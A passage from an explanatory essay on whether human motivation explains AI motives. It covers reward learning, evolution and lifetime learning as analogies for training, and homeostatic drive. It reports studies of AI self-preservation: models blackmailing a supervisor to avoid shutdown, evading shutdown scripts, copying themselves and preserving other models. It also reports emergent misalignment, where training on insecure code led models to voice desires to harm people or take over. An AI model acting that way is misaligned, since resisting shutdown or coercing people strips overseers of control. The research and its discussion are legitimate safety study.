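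Flight is the favourite illustration for all these arguments. Marr wrote that studying perception through neurons alone is like studying bird flight through feathers alone, when one first needs aerodynamics. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, reports that many AI researchers dismiss the differences between brains and networks by saying that aeroplanes fly without flapping. Critics use the same comparison to argue that an ornithologist has little to learn from a jet engine. Aerodynamics explains how both a goose and an airliner stay in the air, but not why the goose flies south in autumn while the airliner goes wherever the airline sends it. The comparison therefore gives good support to a shared theory of an ability, but almost none to a shared theory of what the ability is used for.

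### One learning rule, two sets of rewards

The best case for a likeness that concerns motivation is temporal-difference learning, because the same equation describes both a family of computer programs and the activity of certain brain cells. The learner keeps an estimate, V(s), of how much reward it can expect from each situation s onwards. When it moves from s to a new situation s' and receives a reward r, it computes an error:

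δ = r + γV(s') − V(s)

The error δ is the reward that has just arrived, plus what the learner now expects, minus what it expected before. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The learner then corrects its old estimate by a fraction α of the error:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Computer scientists developed this rule for software. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared δ with recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys. When a monkey received fruit juice unexpectedly, the neurons fired a burst. Once the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, they fired at the signal and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the time the juice was due. The equation gives the same pattern. Unexpected juice makes δ positive, fully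 expected juice makes it zero, and missing juice makes it −V(s), which is negative. Brain tissue and software therefore seem to share something at Marr's middle level, although they are very different at the bottom one.

Suppose two learners, A and B, both use this rule with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and all their estimates start at 0. They live in identical houses, where the left corridor leads to a room with food and the right corridor leads to a room with company. Walking down a corridor gives no reward, and each visit ends in the room. The only difference is that A receives a reward of 1 for food and 0.2 for company, while B receives the reverse.

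On A's first visit to the left, the corridor teaches it nothing, because δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. In the food room δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the room's value rises to 0.5. On the second visit the corridor's error is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and its value rises to 0.225. The room's value rises to 0.75. On the third visit the corridor's error is 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225, which is 0.45 again, and its value reaches 0.45. After many visits to both sides, the estimates settle as follows:

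| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for food | 1 | 0.2 |
| Reward for company | 0.2 | 1 |
| Final value of the left corridor (food) | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Final value of the right corridor (company) | 0.18 | 0.9 |

If each takes the corridor it values more, A goes left and B goes right. Nobody could have predicted these opposite preferences from the learning rule they share, because the rule doesn't determine what a system is motivated to do until somebody specifies the reward.

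Even two learners that share the rule and the rewards can choose differently if they discount future rewards differently. Suppose each must choose between a reward of 0.5 now and a reward of 1 after five steps. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the learner waits. With γ = 0.8, it is worth about 0.33, so the learner takes the smaller reward. Experience matters too, since a learner that never enters the food room cannot learn to prefer it.

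The algorithm does determine some things about motivation, though. Both A and B come to value a corridor that has never rewarded them, because it leads to something that has. If someone removes the food and the company, each learner's estimate for its favourite room halves with every visit. So findings about how wants spread from a reward to the signs of it, or fade when the reward stops, could carry over to any system that learns by this rule. But what the system wants, which is what alignment researchers worry about most, depends on the reward r. That includes caring about a friend, if Byrnes is right that it comes from a specific reward.

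Language models fit the example only loosely. Some reinforcement learning methods used in post-training teach the model to estimate values in much this way, while others score several answers to the same question and compare them. A finished model with fixed weights no longer learns from δ.

The example also shows a difficulty in applying Marr's top level to motives. Marr included the goal of the computation in that level, so saying that a person and a model are alike there means saying that they have the same goal, which the objector denies. Vision researchers can assume a shared goal because people and image classifiers both have to recognise objects, but anyone comparing motives first has to show that the goal is shared.

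### Sharks, dolphins and language models

The levels argument is strongest on abilities. In the 1980s Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the neural networks of the time could not be models of the mind, because they could not reliably recombine known parts the way people do when they understand both "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs". Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, reply that modern networks do this about as well as people when researchers hold both to the same standard. For example, about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 writes have a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. They propose that logic and grammar describe the problem that both humans and networks must solve, and that networks are an increasingly good account of how brains approximate the solution.

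An exchange in the 2026 volume of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* concerns that last step, from a shared problem to a shared method. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, argued that language models can serve as "model systems" for human language, roughly as mice do for human disease. They rely on what Cao and Yamins call the contravariance principle. An easy problem, such as sorting a list of numbers, can be solved in many ways. Harder problems impose more constraints at once, which leaves fewer solutions, so different systems that solve them should end up alike. For example, networks trained only to recognise objects developed edge detectors in their early layers, much like cells in the visual cortex. Futrell and Mahowald expect something similar for language, which must also satisfy many constraints.

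Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, doubts that hard problems force the systems that solve them to work alike. Sharks and dolphins both hunt in the sea, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Resnik also points out that researchers choose laboratory animals using direct evidence about mechanisms. They study flu in ferrets because ferret lungs resemble ours, and tumours in mice because mice share relevant genetic pathways with us. In his thought experiment, two aliens arrive, spend less than a year absorbing nearly everything ever written, and become superb conversationalists. He asks why anybody would expect their brains to work like human ones. He calls the inference from impressive abilities to human-like workings the "argument from amazingness".

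*Across the Levels of Analysis* (Nair and Phillips, 2026) describes evidence that people take longer to read words that are unlikely in their context, and that the probabilities language models assign to words predict this effect well in many languages. But these probabilities don't separate whether a word is related to the topic from whether a reader would expect it at that point. They also don't reproduce how people respond when a sentence swaps who did what to whom, or fully capture how much harder some sentence structures are to read than others. Even an accurate prediction of which words are hard to read wouldn't show how the brain processes them.

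Marr tested such claims by looking at errors, because different algorithms fail in different ways when researchers push them to their limits. He and Tomaso Poggio used human errors to reject their own first theory of how the brain combines the images from two eyes. By this standard, shared failures are better evidence of a shared algorithm than shared successes are. The evidence for language models is mixed. Griffiths and colleagues note that knowledge about the world distorts both people's and models' judgements of whether an argument is valid, but Nair and Phillips cite sentences that mislead people without producing the same pattern of errors in models.

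Brains and language models can also be compared by which languages they learn easily. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that models often learn "impossible" languages, artificial ones with unnatural structures, as easily as real ones. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) dispute this in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to the commentaries. They say that in a central study, which they co-wrote, every impossible variant was harder for the model than English. They add that people in a 2003 experiment learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language, so a learner that can learn such languages isn't necessarily unlike us.

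In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald accept that similar mechanisms are possible but not guaranteed, and that researchers must state which level their claims are about. They still see growing evidence of convergence. For example, transformers keep track of grammatical agreement in a way that resembles an independently proposed theory of how people retrieve words from memory. Futrell and Mahowald also reverse Resnik's example, arguing that if sharks with easily examined brains landed among dolphin scientists, the dolphins would learn a great deal about catching prey, even from the ways the sharks differed from them.

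This is a good argument for studying language models, but it doesn't justify predictions from one system to the other. The dolphins would learn about sharks by examining them. If they assumed that sharks hunt as they do, they might wrongly expect noise that drowns out echoes to disable a shark's electric sense too. Researchers who predict a model's motives from human ones are making the same kind of assumption until they look inside the model or test it. They can use findings about humans to decide what to test for.

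The contravariance principle is also less promising for motives than for language. Learners A and B both solved their problems perfectly but had opposite goals. Futrell and Mahowald suggest that AI agents may work in settings that require them to have goals, such as completing a task for a user. That would constrain an agent to pursue the task somehow, but an agent whose goal is to help the user and one whose goal is a high score could both write working code.

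### Is training more like evolution or like growing up?

Anyone who compares learning processes also has to decide which biological process corresponds to training. The main candidates are evolution and learning within a lifetime, and they have different implications for values. Evolution favoured genes that spread but produced people who use contraception, which makes it the standard example of an optimisation process whose products ignore its objective.

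Quintin Pope, who with Turner proposed studying humans as evidence about alignment, argues that AI training is more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution, and Byrnes has defended the same view. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects an argument that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead of the methods for aligning them, as human abilities leapt ahead of natural selection. He describes evolution as optimisation on two levels, with an outer level that changes the genes that build a brain and an inner level in which the brain learns. At two updates per second for 20 years, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution makes one. When the person dies, everything they learned is lost except what culture has passed on. Gradient descent skips the outer level and directly adjusts the weights that produce a model's behaviour.

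Pope concludes from this that our indifference to spreading our genes is no evidence that a model will drop what its training rewarded when its circumstances change. Each brain starts afresh and keeps learning from its own rewards, so ancient and modern people are products of separate training runs. Nobody alive today was trained in the ancestral environment, so Pope rejects the common claim that evolution trained humans there and then released them into a new environment, where their drives misfired.

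If Pope is right, the rewards in post-training correspond to the brain's reward signals, and the relevant human evidence is how people's values relate to what they have found rewarding. People usually value the kinds of things they have found rewarding. Someone who loved music as a child, for example, rarely wants a world without it. But people don't generally end up valuing the reward signal itself. Most parents would refuse a drug that made them blissful and indifferent to their children, even though reward helped them learn to love those children. By analogy, a model should come to value the kinds of things that training rewarded, more than the reward itself.

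Buckman proposes the opposite mapping, in which gradient descent corresponds to evolution, and a model's learning from its context corresponds to human learning. He points out that people can learn a skill from a few examples and rarely lose one suddenly, whereas gradient descent needs far more data, and training a network on one skill can ruin another. Like a person, a model learns new tasks from a few examples when they are in its context. Evolution, like training, is slow and draws on an enormous amount of experience before the individual starts learning.

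Buckman doesn't discuss values, but under his mapping the trained weights would correspond to an inborn nature, and training reward to reproductive success. A model might then acquire drives that correlated with reward during training but weren't aimed at what developers rewarded, as a taste for sugar once correlated with good nutrition. In new conditions, those drives might no longer correlate with reward. Findings about human upbringing, habit and friendship would apply only to changes within a context, which would disappear when the context ended.

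Buckman supports his mapping with a mathematical point, that under certain assumptions evolution moves traits along the gradient of fitness. Biologists write the change in a population's average traits, z, as the first equation below, and the second is gradient descent:

Δz = G ∇ln w

Δθ = −η ∇L

Here w is average fitness, G describes the heritable variation in the traits, θ stands for the network's weights, and L is the training loss. The resemblance is real, but it doesn't favor either of the two mappings. Successful learning within a lifetime resembles gradient descent in the same way, since it also moves the brain in a direction that reduces error.

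Comparing storage capacity is more informative. Buckman concedes that language models have more parameters than human DNA can account for. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which at 2 bits each take up 750 megabytes. A model with 100 billion weights of 2 bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, about 270 times as much. An adult brain has on the order of 100 trillion synapses, too many for the genome to encode the strength of each. Evolution therefore had to influence people's values indirectly, through reward circuits and rough wiring, and leave the details to learning. Gradient descent, by contrast, can change any weight that a model's values depend on. This difference favours Pope on the question of how values form in training.

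Buckman's mapping describes the finished model better, since its weights stay fixed while it learns from context. Whether evolution's failure could recur in such a model depends on how much learning happens in training and how much from context. Pope argues that to repeat that failure, a developer would have to build an inner learner with an objective that ignores human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. In current models, the ratio is reversed. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has processed 10 million times as much text in training as in a context of 1 million tokens. The ratio would shift towards evolution's if agents kept learning for years from their own notes and experience.

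Lifetime learning is therefore the better guide to post-training, though not to pretraining, in which no action earns a reward. But even if Pope's comparison holds, a model won't necessarily have human values. Learners A and B both learned within a lifetime, but they wanted different things because their rewards differed.

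## Does a language model lack what gives humans their motives?

Somebody had to choose the rewards for learners A and B. An animal's brain has to produce its own rewards because nobody sets them for it. A language model has no part that produces rewards, and this supports the disanalogy objection more strongly than any difference in wiring or learning rule.

### Where a brain's rewards come from

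Much of human motivation originates in the brainstem and the hypothalamus, an almond-sized structure at the base of the brain. Cells there monitor temperature, salt, hormones and blood sugar, and set off responses such as shivering and thirst. They also influence the neurons that release neuromodulators. Dopamine neurons broadcast a signal close to the prediction error of temporal-difference learning. Brainstem cells release serotonin, which affects sleep, appetite and mood. The hypothalamus makes oxytocin, which drives contractions in childbirth and helps some mammals bond with their mates and young. What each chemical does depends on which cells have receptors for it, so adding a variable labelled "oxytocin" to an AI would not by itself make it affectionate.

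Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, builds a model of the world and makes plans, and is of little use at birth. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies the signals it learns from. According to an essay in Asterisk on his theory, evolution could not simply reward survival or reproduction, because the signal would come too late to teach the animal anything. Instead it rewarded intermediate goals such as warmth, food, play and exploration, which differ between species. Beavers may find it rewarding to pick up sticks, although their cortex is built much like a squirrel's.

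In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes claims that every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from this reward system. One of his reasons is that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, just as they have for aggression. He also argues that MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play chess and Go by reinforcement, would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero, and would never start pursuing justice.

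The MuZero example applies to reinforcement learning agents but not to language models. A pretrained language model has never received a reward, but it can write a stirring speech about justice because it learned to continue text by people who cared about justice. Byrnes himself describes this kind of imitation as unlike anything in biology.

### How an innate circuit could respond to a friend

People feel shame when they make a mistake in front of a colleague they admire. The steering subsystem has no concept of a colleague, and evolution could not have told it which neurons would come to represent one. Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits he calls thought assessors, which learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. His best-developed example is laughter:

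1. An innate circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter when a baby detects a little danger, such as tickling, but is otherwise safe.
2. Meanwhile, the cortex learns to recognise more and more complicated situations, from peekaboo to puns.
3. A thought assessor takes input from many cortical neurons and tries to predict when the laughter circuit will fire. It keeps the connections that help it predict and weakens the rest.
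4. Eventually a pun activates the assessor. The steering subsystem receives the prediction as an input to its own rules, and can set off laughter or reward although nobody has tickled anyone.

The reward then affects what the cortex learns next. Byrnes expects a brain to have hundreds or thousands of assessors, mostly in the striatum and areas connected to it. One would predict how rewarding a thought is overall, and others would predict responses such as goosebumps, tears or running away. Friendship would work similarly, with a learned concept of a particular person activating innate social signals.

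The essay in Asterisk collects evidence for parts of this theory. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we would expect if evolution had put most of its detailed instructions there. But these regions also control many separate bodily functions, so they might need many cell types even if Byrnes were wrong about learning. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified hypothalamic circuits in mice that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the animals meet again. This is direct evidence that a mammal can have an innate need for company.

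Songbirds provide better evidence that rewards can depend on something learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether a note comes closer to the memorised song or further from it. These error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, so even a small brain can have many specialised teaching signals.

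None of these studies tested whether thought assessors exist. The assessors' location, number and role in human friendship are conjecture, and the essay says the theory's details are far from validated. Byrnes also assumes that the cortex learns from scratch, while many evolutionary psychologists think it contains innate modules for particular kinds of thinking. If they are right, some human motives might depend on structures outside the steering subsystem. Either way, the brain would have innate machinery that language models lack.

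### Reward as relief

Thought assessors are meant to explain how learned ideas become rewarding. For simpler needs such as food and water, there is a precise mathematical theory of where reward comes from. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from homeostasis, the regulation that keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar near a set point. They define an animal's drive as its distance from the set point:

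D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of a bodily variable, hᵢ* is its set point, and m and n control how the distance counts. The reward for an outcome that changes the body's state by K is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose energy is the only variable, its set point is 100, and m and n both equal 1. An animal at level 60 is 40 units short. If it eats 30 units, it reaches 90 and is only 10 short, so its reward is 40 − 10 = +30. An animal at level 95 that eats the same meal reaches 125, going from 5 units below the set point to 25 above it, so its reward is 5 − 25 = −20. The body's state determines whether the same meal is rewarding or unpleasant.

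Other values of m and n capture more of how animals behave. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single variable is the square of the shortfall. A snack of 10 units is then worth 40² − 30² = 700 to an animal that is 40 units short, but only 20² − 10² = 300 to one that is 20 units short. If the second animal is also 40 units short of water, the snack's value falls to about 46. A very thirsty animal has little interest in food, and biologists see this kind of competition between needs in experiments.

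Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close to the set point as it can over time, provided it discounts future rewards. Without discounting, the rewards along any route add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An animal that went straight from 60 to 90 would earn 30. One that first starved down to 10 would lose 50 and then gain 80, for the same total, even though starving might have killed it. If the later gain counts for only 0.9 of its size, the detour earns −50 + 72 = 22, which is less than the 30 from the direct route.

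The theory also explains why what an animal wants can differ from what its body needs. In an older experiment that the paper reanalyses, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount directly to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and other sensations to estimate how much an outcome will help, and generates the reward before digestion. Saccharin would then be rewarding because its sweetness makes the brain overestimate how much it will help the body. The simulations reproduce several such findings, which supports the theory but doesn't establish that the brain computes this equation.

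### What a language model has instead

A language model's reward is a score given during post-training. The finished model normally receives no score while people use it, whereas a person's brain keeps producing rewards all day. The score also doesn't depend on any bodily need. An automatic check that gives 1 point for a correct answer gives 1 point whether the model has already answered one question or a thousand. Findings about satiety and competing needs should therefore transfer as badly as those about craving. This could make a model's motives less self-limiting than an animal's. An animal stops eating when food becomes unpleasant, but developers would have to train a model deliberately to recognise when it has done enough.

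Some researchers, such as Di Paolo, think the missing body matters more than the missing reward. Byrnes takes a middle position. He cites Christopher Nolan, an acclaimed Irish author who was quadriplegic all his life, and says that engineers could give an AI a virtual body or virtual hormones if it needed them. Nolan's case is good evidence that intelligence does not require much movement, but it is weaker evidence about motives, because he still had a body that got hungry and felt pain.

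However, a homeostatic drive does not require a biological body. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals, hunger is a number in a computer. An engineer could likewise reward a robot for keeping its battery near 100%. That would make the robot's motives more like an animal's, and would also give it a reason to stay running, which current language models do not get from a bodily drive.

### No drives, no dangerous goals?

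In a 2019 Scientific American article, Zador and LeCun argue that AI will not seek dominance because it lacks evolved drives. They point out that intelligent animals differ in how much they seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry makes a related distinction between the fixed drives of evolved creatures and the narrow, context-dependent targets of computer programs.

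Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, objects that evolution producing a survival instinct in animals does not mean a system without an evolutionary history can't have a similar motive. Such a motive could also arise through instrumental convergence. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008, and Nick Bostrom after him, that certain subgoals, including staying in operation, help with almost any final goal.

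*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records an online exchange about the article in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell stated the coffee robot example as a small mathematical problem. The robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee, a human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is 1%, the robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing the button is therefore the best policy, however small the chance of being switched off.

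LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would leave out a safeguard. A penalty of 0.1 for disabling the human makes pressing the button worth 0.9, so the robot leaves the human alone unless the chance of being switched off is above 10%. But the safeguard covers only this button. Russell argued that people deploy systems with badly chosen objectives all the time. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks, and Russell took this as proof that the company had started with the wrong objective. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, concluded that the disagreement was about whether people can align an AI's objectives with human values, and how much risk of failure they should accept.

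Russell's example shows that a system doesn't need evolved drives to resist shutdown, but it doesn't prove that AI systems will resist. David Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that staying on may help with one of an agent's goals but conflict with others, such as respecting what people want. To predict what the agent will do, we need to know all of its goals and how much each one counts. Byrnes similarly says that instrumental convergence depends on how much an agent cares about the future state of the world, especially in the distant future. He still expects companies to build agents that care about this, because they get more done.

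LeCun also made the testable claim that the robot has no further reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, so people can turn it off. An animal, by contrast, still fears death after it finishes a task.

### Do models resist being switched off?

The best-known experiments deliberately put models in a difficult position. In the 2025 tests reported in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a model working as an office assistant learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic had removed the ethical ways to achieve the model's goals, and reports that models generally preferred those when they were available. According to Quanta Magazine, a similar story about a chatbot copying itself to another server led Geoffrey Hinton to conclude that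 such systems "want to survive like we do". In that case, the researchers had told the chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs and had supplied an email that explained how to make the copy.

The research group Palisade used a simpler set-up, in which models solved a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when nobody had told them to allow it. Telling them to allow it in the user's prompt reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The strictest wording reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. Models were less likely to obey the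 instruction when it was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Palisade told ScienceAlert that a drive to complete the assigned task was a more likely cause than a will to survive.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a Google DeepMind team thought that the instructions were ambiguous, because the user had also asked for the maths problems. Under the original instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro immediately complied with the shutdown in only 7% of trials. Warning it in advance that it must comply raised this to 84%, and making clear that shutdown took priority over everything else raised it to 100%. The figure stayed at 100% when the team told the model that it would be wiped and replaced. The team also tested LeCun's case, in which the request comes after the task is finished. Gemini complied in all 1,000 trials, even under the original instructions.

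These results are strong evidence against a strong survival drive in the models tested, but they are less clear about the alternatives. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that the model might still recognize that staying on was useful but prioritize an explicit instruction. Another distinguished a narrow reason to stay on, that shutdown would interrupt the current task, from a general tendency toward self-preservation regardless of the task. The narrow reason was enough to explain the data. Google DeepMind also found that Gemini often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

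*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) dealt with some of these problems by adding shutdown requests to recordings of agents in the middle of software work. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from the authorised operator. In 63,000 tests of seven models, overall non-compliance rates on the three sets of tasks were 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4%. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate on any set, at 11.7%.

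Without the signature check, models often disobeyed many more requests to stop. On a set of command-line tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 disobeyed 23% of requests when it could not verify them and none when it could. That looks more like caution about forged instructions than a wish to keep running. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely resisted genuine requests, but it also stopped for 26 of 32 fake ones that the researchers hid in files, while Fable 5 stopped for one.

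Distrust cannot explain all the remaining cases, because some models verified the request and still carried on. They often gave reasons related to the work. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, postponed one confirmed shutdown because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it. Models also resisted least when the message said the task had been cancelled, which suggests that they resisted in order to finish the task. A model that wanted to survive would have had no reason to resist that message less, because it would shut the model down just as surely as the others.

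### Telling the explanations apart

Biyani and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. The best way to learn about motives is to change one circumstance at a time, and *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) did this most systematically. It tested ten models on seven realistic office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as tampering with shutdown controls or taking another team's budget. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those.

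Blocking the official procedure raised the rate from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Where the rules permitted the shortcut, making it useless for the task lowered the rate by 7.6 percentage points. Adding existential stakes to the prompt lowered it by only half a point. We would expect this pattern if models take shortcuts because they help with the task. But only some of the tasks involved a threatened shutdown, so the experiment is better evidence about instrumental behaviour in general than about self-preservation.

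Some behaviour is harder to explain by the task. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a test by Migliarini and colleagues in which a model decides whether new software should replace old software. The model is sometimes told that it is the old system and sometimes the new one. It shows a bias if it exaggerates the cost of switching when it is the old system and dismisses the same cost when it is the new one. The model has no unfinished job to protect, although it might be playing an incumbent the way a person would. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) mentions work by Potter and colleagues in which models acted to preserve another model, which a drive for one's own survival would not explain.

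A language model might acquire motives by imitation. Its pretraining data includes many stories in which a computer tries to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Claude 4 treated the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

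The training result shows that text can change this behaviour, but good stories might reduce blackmail regardless of its cause. The effect of the name could mean either that the model was acting out a fictional character or that its safety training was attached mainly to the name Claude. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained models on example answers that objected to shutdown because it would mean losing accumulated context and unfinished work, and the models then made similar arguments in new conversations. This at least confirms that text is enough to produce something that looks like self-preservation in a model with no bodily variable to protect.

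The explanations make different predictions:

| Why the model resists | Its task is already finished | The instruction to allow shutdown is clear and verified | The AI in the scenario has a different name |
|---|---|---|---|
| It values survival for its own sake | Still resists | May still resist | Little change |
| Staying on helps with its task | Complies | Complies if it gives instructions priority | Little change |
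| Its instructions are ambiguous | Complies | Complies | Little change |
| It imitates AIs in stories | Depends on the story | Depends on the story | May change a lot |

A useful experiment would be to ask a model to shut down in the middle of a task and tell it, truthfully, that another system will finish the work equally well, so shutdown wouldn't harm the task. A model that cared only about the task should comply, while one that valued its own survival should resist as much as before. Researchers could repeat the test with the model under several names, using a verified shutdown request each time, to see how much of any remaining resistance came from the character it was playing.

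## Can human-like motives come from human text instead?

Someone who accepts all these differences can still expect language models to have something like human motives. Models learn to write by predicting what people wrote, and people's writing is full of their wants, fears and loyalties. A model might not need a hypothalamus to act as though it cared about a friend, because it was trained on text about so many people who cared about theirs. In the numbered argument, imitation would serve the same function as M.

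### Copying without wanting to

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes explains how this could happen. When a model writes, it draws each word from the probabilities it learned for predicting people's words. If nine out of ten people in the training text answer "thank you" with something friendly, the model will do so about nine times in ten. Byrnes calls this the "magical transmutation" of observations into behaviour.

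Brains don't turn predictions directly into actions. A person listening to a friend predicts sounds, while a person speaking sends commands to the muscles of the mouth and larynx, and no simple rule converts one into the other. Byrnes argues that people imitate others only because they want to, consciously or not, and that this desire comes from the brain's rewards. For example, you become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. A pretrained model will write like either person, depending on the context.

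This is one of the deepest differences between a model and a brain, and it also makes the model's behaviour resemble ours. Byrnes thinks the model acquires human-like desires and habits along with the behaviour, because they underlie it.

He attributes about 99% of a current model's skilled behaviour to imitation and supports the figure with what he calls a "somewhat-made-up" example about a difficult mathematical proof. The probabilities are his guesses. The last column shows how many times the probability doubles at each stage.

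| Stage of training | Byrnes's guess at the chance of a correct proof | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1e-50 (1 divided by 1 followed by 50 zeros) | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| After reinforcement learning from human or AI ratings | 1% | 3 |
| After reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks | 30% | 5 |

By this count, pretraining supplies about 95% of the improvement, which roughly matches his claim. But most of those 156 doublings come from learning to write intelligible text. Shifting a model between characters it can already write takes far fewer. Raising a ruthless character's share of the output from 1% to 99% takes fewer than seven doublings, and post-training supplies about eight in Byrnes's example. Post-training could therefore add little to a model's abilities and still determine its motives.

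### The Assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, develop the idea of imitation into a theory of AI assistants. They gave a pretrained model the start of a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. The model continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference, which required it to represent what David wanted. A persona is a character that a model can simulate this way, and pretraining teaches the model to simulate a huge range of them, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots.

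According to the theory, post-training selects and refines one persona, the Assistant. A chatbot's reply is the model's continuation of a dialogue in which the Assistant speaks next, so the way to predict the reply is to ask what the Assistant would do.

The formal version in *The persona selection model* treats training examples as evidence about who the Assistant is. If x is a request and y is the reply that training reinforces, the probability of each persona changes roughly by Bayes' rule:

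P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, persona) × P(persona)

The theory's best evidence is an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and the models began to express desires to harm people or take over the world. The formula links these desires to insecure code, which otherwise has no obvious connection with them.

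Suppose that before this training the model gives 99% probability to a conscientious Assistant and 1% to a malicious one. Suppose also that a conscientious programmer puts a security hole in one program in 1,000, and a malicious programmer in one in two. After a single insecure program, the odds of a conscientious Assistant against a malicious one are 99 × 0.001 to 1 × 0.5, or about 0.1 to 0.5, so the probability of the malicious one has risen from 1% to 83%. (These numbers are invented, and real training changes the weights much more gradually.) A malicious character would also want to do other harmful things, so the misbehaviour spreads beyond code.

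Suppose instead that the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about security. Both characters would probably comply, so the reply is not evidence of malice and the odds stay at 99 to 1. Developers use this idea in a remedy called inoculation prompting. They keep the insecure programs in the training data but rewrite the requests to ask for insecure code, and the trained model does not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which produces a good actor, whereas praise for real bullying produces a bully.

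The lack of side effects under inoculation prompting may have a simpler explanation that doesn't involve character. When the prompt includes a request for insecure code, the model already assigns such code a high probability, so its prediction error is small and training changes the weights less. This does not easily explain the content of the side effects in other experiments, though. Models trained to talk like the good Terminator of the second film behaved like the murderous one of the first when told that the year was 1984. Models trained to use archaic bird names answered other questions as if they were living in the nineteenth century, for example by giving the number of US states as 38. Writers who use old bird names tend to be from the past, and a model that had learned about such writers would generalise in this way.

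Assistants also describe themselves as human when nobody has trained them to. Claude has explained sugar cravings by referring to "our ancestors", and a Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When Claude Opus 4 was given the start of a sentence about its secret goal, it completed the sentence by saying the goal was to make paperclips. Its training probably never rewarded an interest in paperclips, but the example is common in writing about dangerous AI.

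### What post-training inherits

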